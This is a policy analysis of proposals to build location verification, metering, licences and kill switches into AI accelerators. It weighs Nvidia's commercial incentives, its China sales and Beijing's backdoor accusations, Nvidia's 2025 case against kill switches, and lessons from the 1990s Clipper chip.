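# Chipmakers' incentives and public positions on building governance features into AI accelerators

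## What chipmakers are asked to build, and who would build it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first made for drawing video games and suits AI because it does many calculations at once. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are more specialised and are useful for little besides machine learning. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres to train AI models and run them for customers.

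Few firms can design a competitive accelerator, and nobody can build a leading AI model without a great many of them, so the chips are an obvious place for a government to exert some control over AI. So far that control is mostly legal. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful accelerators to China. A governance feature would build control into the product itself. It is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) or its supporting software that lets someone other than the operator verify or limit where the chip runs or what it does. Whether such features get built depends largely on the chip companies, which have their own commercial reasons for wanting or not wanting them.

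### Export controls and treaties

Export controls apply at the point of sale. After that, the exporter knows little beyond what the buyer chooses to report, which leaves room for diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months.

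BIS has too few people to follow chips through a chain like that. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls depend on checking the end user and detecting diversion after the sale, but provide no way to do either. A chip that could prove its own location would meet part of that need.

The other reason to want governance features is more speculative. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how countries such as the United States and China could check that each was keeping to an agreed limit on AI. Inspectors would first have to know where the chips were, and then show that the known chips were not carrying out a forbidden training run, for instance by accounting for so many chip-hours that too few remained for a violation. Human inspectors could start on the first task immediately by counting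 chips and installing cameras, if states let them in. Chips that reported remotely would make these visits unnecessary and might reveal only a rough location.

These two uses call for very different engineering, because a smuggler mostly wants to resell the chips, while a state that cheats on a treaty has physical possession of them and the laboratories and time to work on them. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Requests to chipmakers therefore range from a firmware update to a new kind of product.

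### The features, by how much power they give away

Remote attestation gives an outsider the least information and control. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a cryptographic proof of its identity and the firmware it runs. On Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, it works roughly as follows. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each GPU at manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. On request, it issues a signed report on its own state, which a checker compares with what a genuine, unaltered chip should produce. Nvidia already runs a Remote Attestation Service to do this, since cloud customers want to know that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. Attestation alone doesn't show where the chip is or restrict what anyone does with it.

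Location verification checks that a chip is in the country or data centre where it is supposed to be. The method with the most support, detailed in the next part, combines attestation with timing measurements.

Metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could total those used in a training run without relying on the developer's own report. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But Nvidia made them for debugging, and they are open to anyone with access to the firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes a sturdier design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up at most 400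 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half of one per cent, so space on the chip is evidently not the obstacle. Time might be an obstacle, since one estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development at the leading chip firms, then another four years for the new chips to become common enough to matter.

The features described so far only give the outsider information. A usage licence that expires gives the outsider control, because the chip works fully only while it holds a current, signed licence. In a scheme from RAND, a research institute, a GPU whose licence has lapsed drops to 1% of its performance. Petrie's blocks impose a similar limit by counting computations. Each computation uses up part of an allowance, and when the allowance reaches zero, the blocks halt the logic they guard and the chip fails.

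*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious version. The accelerator would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all traffic in and out. That processor could require a licence for computations above some size, or stop the chip from running unless it was near a trusted server. It could also block a chip whose operator had not installed a firmware update in, say, three months. The proposal leaves open who would write the rules, with candidates ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

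The most extreme option is remote disabling, in which an outside party uses a kill switch to turn a chip off from a distance. A licence differs in that the chip stops unless the outsider renews it. An operator might not see much difference, because an authority that declines to renew a licence also switches the chip off, just with a delay. Ansari therefore treats non-renewal as a form of remote disablement, and thinks the main objection is political, because whoever holds that authority has leverage over every country that bought the chips. Petrie and colleagues are also wary of remote disabling. Their enclosure can destroy the chip if someone tries to break in, but they would keep the circuit that does this separate from everything else so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

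Public arguments about these features often conflate location checks with kill switches and backdoors. As Transformer points out, checking a chip's location by measuring signal delay requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

### How a delay becomes a distance

Satellite positioning is no use here because the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and fairly easy to fake. The delay method depends on no signal travelling faster than light.

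1. A "landmark" server at a known place picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and that it did so after receiving the number, since nobody could have signed an unpredictable number in advance.
4. The server stops the clock. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

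If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, where street vendors have openly sold smuggled H100s. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a round trip through fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds. A cautious verifier might allow for a radio link over part of the route and use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. That raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

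The result is an upper limit on the chip's distance, because signing time, indirect cable routes and delays at routers all make the chip look farther away than it is. If the chip spent 4 of those 10 milliseconds on the signature, it is within 600 km, but the server cannot separate signing time from travel time. A slow reply therefore proves little. A chip in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection can look just like a chip in Shenzhen, so a verifier would repeat the test, keep the fastest answer and want landmarks close to the big data centres. Using several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

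Forwarding the challenge to a chip in another country doesn't help a smuggler cheat location verification, because the detour adds delay. Scher and Thiergart worry about someone extracting the chip's private key. Anyone who has the key can put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark and answer on the chip's behalf while the chip runs elsewhere. The scheme is therefore only as secure as the physical protection around the key, which the vendor has to provide. A smuggler could also never answer the challenge. A chip that doesn't respond is suspicious, but location verification alone won't stop it from running. Stopping it would require tying the check to a licence, which moves the feature into the more powerful class.

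Estimates of the cost differ, but all are small by the industry's standards. Ansari reports one study's estimate of under $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. The think tank's figures in Transformer, 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, come to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100s used Google's ordinary cloud service for its landmarks, so a working system may not need dedicated machines. Engineering cost therefore seems unlikely to decide whether chipmakers build this feature.

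### What only the vendor can do

Governments can require a function by law and buyers can require it by contract, but they cannot easily add it to a finished accelerator themselves. The vendor decides which circuits go into the chip and writes the firmware that runs on them. It also holds the signing key, a secret key used to approve firmware so that the vendor's devices will accept it. Even if a regulator wrote a working location-checking program, it could not install the program in an H100's firmware unless Nvidia signed it.

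The same arrangement lets the vendor use a signed update to add features to chips it sold long ago, provided they already have the necessary circuits. Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the key that location verification requires. One estimate in the article was that a rollout could take as little as six months. Features that need new circuits, such as tamper-resistant metering and licences enforced in silicon, would take longer, because a major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years.

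Verification is still possible if a chip vendor refuses to help, but it is slower and more intrusive, and probably easier to evade. Cloud companies keep records of chip-hours and power use for billing, which a regulator could ask to see, although each company's records cover only its own machines. Scher and Thiergart also discuss adding a secondary processor next to existing chips, and think one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

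Congress and Nvidia, the market leader, have both taken up location verification in particular. The Chip Security Act, a bill, would require it for exported chips. Nvidia announced wider compliance measures on 30 November 2026. Under these, neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

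### The companies

Nvidia matters most by a wide margin. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* gives estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, of the computing power that the main designers shipped between April and June 2026:

| Designer | Share of computing power shipped |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% |
| Google | 25.4% |
| Amazon | 4.6% |
| AMD | 4.1% |
| Huawei | 3.2% |

These are shares of computing power, not of chips or money. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates are rough, with most 90% confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two, and Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon figures. Nvidia's lead over AMD, the other main GPU seller, is roughly 15 to 1 in computing power and 10 to 1 in revenue. Nvidia's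 data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to July, and AMD's took in $8.5 billion in the three months to September.

Intel is missing from the table because Epoch AI doesn't track it. Its share of the world's AI computing capacity can't be big, since the companies in the table account for the large majority. But Intel has relevant experience from selling customers the right to unlock functions already present in its processors, through a product called Intel On Demand. Ansari notes that this resembles an expiring licence.

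Google and Amazon are among the largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, and rent out their own chips through their cloud services. Google designs the overall architecture of its chip, the TPU, while Broadcom, a chip designer, handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes most of Nvidia's processors. Adding a circuit to the TPU would require a decision by Google and work by Broadcom's engineers.

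Hyperscalers are also the main buyers of accelerators. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of Nvidia's largest customers therefore design chips that compete with its own. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has fallen to 39%, from over 80% in 2023–2025. The estimate covers contracts for later years, so it is consistent with a 62.5% share of current shipments. It suggests that a buyer who disliked something in Nvidia's chips could switch suppliers, though probably not quickly. An investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times says that moving AI work off Nvidia is slow and costly, and that TPUs cannot replace GPUs for every job.

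For any of these companies, the decision to build a governance feature depends on the sales it would gain and lose, the penalties it would avoid and the cost of building it.

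## Sales in China and Beijing's reaction to trackable chips

A governance feature seems most likely to cost a chipmaker money in China. Chinese buyers would probably assume that a chip able to report its location reports it to the US government. Nvidia has told investors that even draft bills calling for such features deter Chinese customers. This claim is hard to test because, over the same period, the US government blocked Nvidia's sales to China, then allowed them again and asked for a share of the revenue, while the Chinese government pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

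### What the Chinese market was worth

Nvidia publishes its revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The first three rows below come from its annual report, and the last comes from the quarterly report it filed in August (Nvidia, 2026).

| Period | Revenue from customers based in China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
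| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | 7% |

Sales in China fell by about a fifth in dollars from their peak year. China's share of total sales halved in a single year mostly because sales elsewhere grew so fast.

In late 2025, Nvidia switched from sorting its revenue by shipping destination to sorting it by the location of customers' headquarters (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026), so older China figures don't match the ones above. The new method also doesn't show where the chips go. In the three months to July 2026, customers based in China brought in $7.9 billion, almost twice as much as a year earlier. But Nvidia says its shipments of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) to China in that quarter made up under 1% of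 data-centre revenue, which is less than $0.9 billion.

Gaming and workstation GPUs, which Nvidia can still ship to China, almost certainly don't account for all of the other $7 billion. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from PCs, workstations and similar products was $7.2 billion that quarter, so China would have had to buy nearly all of them. Some of the money probably came from networking equipment, or from companies based in China or Hong Kong that buy for customers elsewhere.

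AMD faced the same licence requirement in 2025 for its own cut-down chip, the MI308. Its data-centre business was much smaller than Nvidia's, so it had less money at risk, though not necessarily a smaller share of its sales.

### The H20 and the summons

After the US government banned Nvidia from selling its better accelerators in China, the company sold the H20 there, a chip with its performance reduced to meet the export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had already committed to buy. Its revenue from customers based in China fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter ending in April to $4.0 billion in the quarter ending in July. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the July quarter, though a customer outside China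 bought about $650 million worth.

Nvidia's executive pay rules also indicate the expected damage. According to The Energy Mag, the top revenue goal for executives that year dropped automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 controls. Nvidia's revenue for the year was $215.9 billion, above even the original goal.

By late July 2025, sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China looked likely to resume. The company said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that US officials had begun reviewing licences for the H20 around then. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the chip.

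Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report of the regulator alleging "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips, which it said could track their own location and be shut down remotely. As evidence, the regulator cited unnamed "US AI experts" who had supposedly revealed this. The report mentions no test of an H20 and no suspicious circuit or firmware. A reader's comment under the post quotes Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who said he was sceptical of a deliberate backdoor and pointed to the lack of detail.

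Nvidia traces the accusation to US legislative proposals for mandatory features in chips. It doesn't name a bill, but the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, fits the description. The regulator may also have turned the American argument that a firmware update could add location checks to existing Nvidia chips into a claim about what the H20 already did. The worry has some basis, but the operator would still have to install such an update, and a remote shutdown command couldn't reach a data centre cut off from outside networks.

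MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied that its GPUs contained kill switches, spyware or backdoors. In its account of the episode more than a year later, Nvidia mentions no finding against the H20 and says only that it will answer any follow-up questions.

### Licences that produced few sales

Washington granted the first H20 licences in August 2025. President Trump would allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. On Nvidia's earnings call that month, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned investors that such a request could lead to litigation and help competitors who didn't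 have to pay.

Nvidia had earned about $60 million from the H20 under those licences by its annual report in February 2026, so the 15% share would have been only $9 million. According to VectorShift, H20 sales were roughly $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion. In Climateer Investing's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. She didn't mention backdoors in that explanation.

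In later filings, Nvidia said more directly that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Beijing encouraged companies to buy from Chinese suppliers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products. It also made them seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that complied with US rules, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. On 15 September 2025, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The regulator said Nvidia had done so by offering Chinese customers the degraded chips that US law required.

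Much the same happened with the H200, a full Hopper chip much stronger than the H20. Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025, and the first licence followed in February 2026. The licences covered small amounts for specific customers, and each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection before going to China. Chips entering the United States were subject to a 25% import tariff, which gave the government a formal way to collect its share, something the 15% deal had lacked. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. Because the inspection took place before shipment to China, it could not show where a chip went afterwards.

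Beijing restricted these purchases too. Nvidia took a further charge of $0.4 billion, and by the end of July had shipped only a fraction of what Washington allowed. In August it told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Kress, by then interim chief executive, disclosed the figure on 17 November and said Nvidia was no longer shipping those products to China (Mathur, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). Eastland describes the same $2.4 billion as revenue from less advanced chips. It was about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue reported in Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

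Kress gave no reason for stopping. The day before, the US administration had moved to tighten oversight of chip exports to several countries, but this concerned overseas data centres that give Chinese companies remote access. H200 sales to China itself were still possible case by case. Washington, Beijing or Nvidia could have ended the trade.

### Did distrust cost Nvidia sales?

The most easily measured loss of sales in China came from US controls. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from customers based in China fell by $5.7 billion after the licence requirement of April 2025, before the Chinese regulator said anything about backdoors. Washington has also refused to let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, so nobody knows how many Chinese companies would have bought them.

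From August 2025, the US licence rule no longer fully explains Nvidia's weak sales in China, because some customers had licences and still bought very little. Either distrust of the chips or a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers could explain this. Nvidia blames distrust, at least partly. In its list of risks for investors, it says that draft bills can hurt its business even if they never become law, and gives the Chinese questions about the H20 as an example, "discouraging customers from purchasing our products". This is direct testimony from the company that lost the sales. But companies list almost any possible problem in that part of a filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Nvidia had an interest in making the bills look damaging. It did not estimate the effect in dollars.

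Much of what Beijing did fits industrial policy better than security concerns. The antitrust complaint was that Nvidia sold China chips that were too weak. A government that thought the chips were dangerous would be unlikely to object to that. Another Chinese agency endorsed efficiency standards for new and renovated data centres that could exclude some Nvidia products on grounds unrelated to security. Import approvals also let Beijing adjust the flow of foreign chips to what Chinese chipmakers can supply, whereas a regulator convinced that the chips had a kill switch would be more likely to ban them all.

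Chinese buyers don't act as if they fear the hardware. Some pay smugglers for banned Nvidia chips, which come without the usual vendor support. Legal purchases rose to $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026, while Congress was still working on the Chip Security Act. That rise would be hard to explain if the prospect of trackable chips were keeping customers away. Distrust may matter more for particular users. IDC, a market research firm, says that government agencies and telecoms companies are among those adopting the Chinese-dominated alternatives to GPUs. Such organisations have more reason than most to worry about foreign control, but they are also the buyers Beijing can most easily direct.

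So distrust probably cost Nvidia much less than either government's policy did. The accusation may still have given Beijing a public reason for restrictions it wanted anyway.

The effect of a real feature is harder to predict. Nvidia says the H20 had no tracking function or kill switch, but Beijing accused it anyway. When Beijing is otherwise willing to let the chips in, it seems that a location check Nvidia openly admits to would cause much more trouble than a rumour, because Chinese officials could cite the company's own documentation. The accusation could also support the opposite conclusion, that leaving the features out does not protect Nvidia and adding them would therefore do little further harm. For most of the time since August 2025, Beijing has not been willing to let the chips in.

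### Practically zero, or a third of the market

Baptista and Pan report that IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier but still 34% of the market, ahead of Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, with 28%. By contrast, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the company's share of the Chinese market practically zero.

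Licensed H200s cannot account for all 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's half-year count for China. Nvidia's Hopper shipments to China brought in less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to July. Even if that revenue is doubled to cover the half-year and all of it came from H200s, 678,000 chips would average about $2,600 each, far below the price of an H200. IDC must therefore have counted a lot of other hardware. It didn't specify which Nvidia products it included, or whether its total covered smuggled chips such as the B200 and B300, which Nvidia may not export to China. Many of the units could also be weaker cards that need no licence.

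Huang and IDC were probably measuring different things. Huang's claim is close to true of the data-centre accelerators that Nvidia could legally sell to China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia similarly says in its August filing that it is "effectively foreclosed" from that market. IDC counted units, so a less powerful card counts as much as an H200, and IDC's total might include smuggled chips. Nvidia's share of the computing power sold in China would be more informative, but neither figure gives it.

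However, "practically zero" does not fit the following quarter. Huang has estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and sales of $2.4 billion a quarter would have come to $9.6 billion over a year, nearly a fifth of that. He has also used the lost market as an argument against export controls, which gives him a reason to prefer the lower number.

Chinese suppliers are gaining. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the half-year, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. GPU shipments fell by 26%, while shipments of other accelerators rose by nearly 80% and overtook them. IDC also thinks competition is shifting from the speed of a single chip to how well many chips work together, which would help suppliers whose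 individual chips are weaker.

### What is left to lose

After November 2026, a location check on licensed accelerators would not directly reduce Nvidia's current sales in China. Nvidia, which cannot or will not sell these chips there, has stopped shipping them and forecasts no data-centre computing revenue from the country.

The prospect of returning to the Chinese market still has some value to Nvidia. Even on the far too generous assumption that the whole $50 billion market reopened and Nvidia took all of it, the company's revenue would rise by about 11% from the level of the latest quarter. If Nvidia instead has a one-in-ten chance of winning half the market, the expected gain is $2.5 billion a year, around half a per cent of its present sales. These odds are only illustrative, but they would have to be much higher for China to dominate the company's decision about a chip it sells worldwide.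 They may also be getting worse. Eastland reports that Congress is close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Nvidia says it could return to the Chinese market only with a product that both Washington and Beijing approve. A location check might make Washington more willing to grant an export licence, but it might also give Beijing a reason to block the import. Before the market closed, Nvidia could hope to satisfy both governments by selling a slower chip, but there is no obvious equivalent compromise on location reporting.

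Beijing could also hurt Nvidia's other business. Customers based in China still brought in $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, mostly from sales other than licensed accelerators. The Mellanox case could end in fines or in restrictions on Nvidia's networking products. An openly trackable accelerator might provoke Beijing into imposing such penalties, although it has already threatened them for other reasons.

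Some chips are smuggled into China through other countries, and Nvidia earns as much from them as from any others. Location verification that worked would stop some of this smuggling and so reduce Nvidia's sales, regardless of what Chinese buyers thought of the feature. The amount of revenue involved is unknown. The loss would matter less while chips are scarce, because other customers would buy the chips that smugglers didn't, and Nvidia said in August that it was short of supply.

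Nvidia's larger fear is that Chinese rivals will grow strong at home and then compete with it elsewhere. It says that its exclusion from the Chinese market has already helped competitors attract developers and customers, and it worries that popular open AI models, which include China's DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, might come to run mainly on other companies' chips. Developers lost this way are hard to win back, because moving software to another company's processors takes work. But export controls and Beijing's own policies already have this effect, and they protect Huawei's home market whether or not Nvidia's chips can report their location. A governance feature would add to the threat mainly in third countries, if buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia came to prefer Huawei's chips because Washington couldn't track them. For now, much of Huawei's output will probably stay in China, because its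 share of world supply is small and IDC expects accelerator shipments in China to grow by 19% this year.

Nvidia required foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring software less than two weeks after Kress said that shipments to China had ended. By then it had few accelerator sales in China left to protect, but Congress was also about to require something similar.

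## Nvidia's 2025 argument against kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia also objects to built-in controls on security grounds that would apply to customers everywhere, not only in China. Its fullest statement of this objection is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post that chief security officer David Reber published on 5 August 2025.

The post appeared five days after the Chinese summons and flatly denies that Nvidia's chips contain any of the three things in its title. Reber also argues that they never should, which seems to be aimed at Washington. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, wanted AI chips to report their location and diverted chips to be unable to boot. Reuters reported that his plan would give the Commerce Department six months to write the rules.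 The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, combined location verification with an assessment of mechanisms to stop unauthorised use. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) notes that people commonly called the second part a kill switch. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the White House was also considering chip tracking. Reber does not mention location verification by name.

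### Reber's case

Nvidia argued in 2025 that a kill switch is a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure can bring down the whole system. The company said that hackers and hostile states will find the switch and use it, and that nobody can remove it afterwards because it is in the hardware. It also said that a kill switch makes buyers distrust American technology even if nobody ever uses it.

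Reber contrasts this with "defence in depth", layering several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. He also lists uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. These examples make a remote shutdown sound alarming, but the proposals in Congress mainly concerned export-controlled accelerators, which are used in data centres.

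Supporters of a kill switch had compared it to the functions that find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replies that those are optional software controlled by the user. Someone other than the GPU's owner would control a kill switch. He compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He does not object to diagnostics, performance monitoring or security patches, provided the customer knows about them and agrees.

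This distinction combines four differences: whether the function is in software or hardware, whether it is optional, who gives the command, and whether the user knows about it. A phone finder and a secret kill switch differ in all four ways, so the contrast looks clear. A location check that Nvidia added by firmware update under a legal mandate would fit neither of Reber's categories. It would be software and customers would know about it, but they would have to accept it and the result would go to someone else.

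### How well the claims hold up

The claim about a single point of failure is strongest for a kill switch that one authority controls. Anyone who stole that authority's key could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Designers could make theft harder by requiring signatures from several parties. But every chip would still contain a circuit that turns it off, and a bug in that circuit might let an attacker bypass the signatures.

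However, Nvidia already carries a similar risk in its firmware signing key. Anyone who stole the key could approve malicious firmware that Nvidia's GPUs would accept. Operators would still have to install that firmware, so the damage would probably spread more slowly than damage from a shutdown command. Reber calls hard-coded, single-point controls "always a bad idea", but Nvidia's reliance on the key suggests that the industry accepts some concentrated risks when it gets enough in return, though that is little reason to add another.

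Attackers would certainly look for a kill switch. Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in ordinary processors that let programs read data they should not see, as weaknesses that governments and industry rushed to fix. The flaws also support his argument because skilled designers overlooked them for years, and similarly skilled designers would build the kill switch. This makes a successful attack plausible but not inevitable. Nvidia asks customers to trust that attackers won't extract its remote attestation keys, and it could protect a kill switch's keys with the same techniques.

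Reber overstates the law when he writes that it requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not create them. The US law CALEA has required telephone companies to build in wiretap access since 1994. Intruders later abused wiretap systems, however, which supports his broader warning about backdoors.

Reber's claim about permanence is true of circuits but not of firmware, because Nvidia could patch or withdraw a location check that it had delivered as an update. That flexibility is a problem for a regulator, since an operator might reinstall older firmware that lacks the check. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary. A regulator who wanted the check to withstand a determined operator would therefore push for more of the permanence that Reber objects to.

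Whether buyers would lose trust is a question about the market. The one historical case Reber offers is the Clipper chip.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that went between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. Matt Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the US government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up a replacement system, which became the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to put it in the box instead. The government promised to buy a large number of the boxes. A planning document published by EPIC (1993), a privacy group, mentions 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each. Other manufacturers had a different incentive, because the United States regulated encryption as a munition but let companies that used Clipper export strong encryption freely.

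Clipper relied on key escrow, in which the government keeps copies of the keys. Each chip had a permanent unit key, and two federal agencies would each hold one of the two pieces needed to reconstruct it. The chips encrypted each call with a temporary session key and had to exchange a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The LEAF contained the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, all encrypted with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared.

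Police with legal authority would record the call and open the LEAF with the family key. They would then send the serial number to the two agencies, combine the two pieces of the unit key, and use it to recover the session key, which would decrypt the call.

To stop users from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But it didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the LEAF's checksum, not whether the LEAF contained the real session key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed how to exploit this. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random strings on their own chip until one passed, then send it in place of the real LEAF. The receiving chip would accept it, but police who opened it would find a meaningless serial number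 and key.

The search takes 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds for one encryption call to his prototype card. If each attempt took that long, the search would take around 40 minutes, which is impractical before a phone call but acceptable for an email.

Blaze worked at AT&T's research laboratory. According to a 1994 article archived by EFF, a digital rights group, the company replied that he had tested Tessera, a related card for computers, and that telephone users couldn't access the LEAF. That restriction made the attack harder on a phone, but Blaze said the chip in the Tessera card included all of Clipper's functions. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, maintained that the system still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps.

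Reber writes that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". The flaw Blaze found let users evade the government's access, but it didn't cause the kind of harm Reber warns about, such as letting outsiders listen to calls. Blaze did worry that the growing database of keys would attract eavesdroppers, but too few people used Clipper to find out whether it would.

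The Clipper chip failed commercially. AT&T was the only company to release a full product with it. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the device's only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years. According to Crypto Museum, each programmed chip cost $26, while software could increasingly do the encryption for almost nothing. Blaze thinks this price difference alone would have kept the market from accepting Clipper, so its poor sales are weak evidence about whether buyers trusted it.

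Distrust abroad had far more to do with the end of the wider policy than Blaze's discovery did. The government kept promoting other forms of key escrow until about 1997. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and campaign groups for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was most likely decisive. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it, so American companies' foreign customers would probably have bought elsewhere.

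But Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, says "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim about those customers. He thinks companies might have made escrow acceptable by, for example, keeping Turkish customers' keys in Turkey. Baker was on the losing side and may be too optimistic, but Jim Dempsey, who worked for a group on the other side, largely agrees. He says the argument became almost immovable whether or not it was true. Nvidia's warning about trust could likewise sway Congress without much evidence.

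### How far Clipper resembles a location check

*The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that a location check would not repeat the problems of the Clipper chip. The argument is that the check needs no new hardware, can't read anyone's data, and would be run openly by companies, whereas Clipper used a secret cipher.

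The point about data matters most. A signed location reply proves which chip answered a random number and how quickly. It contains nothing about the customer's models or calculations, and a thief could not use stolen records to decrypt either. The claim that no new hardware is needed also seems right for the delay method, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a firmware update as one way to introduce it. Openness would help outside experts find mistakes before smugglers did, but customers still could not opt out of the check.

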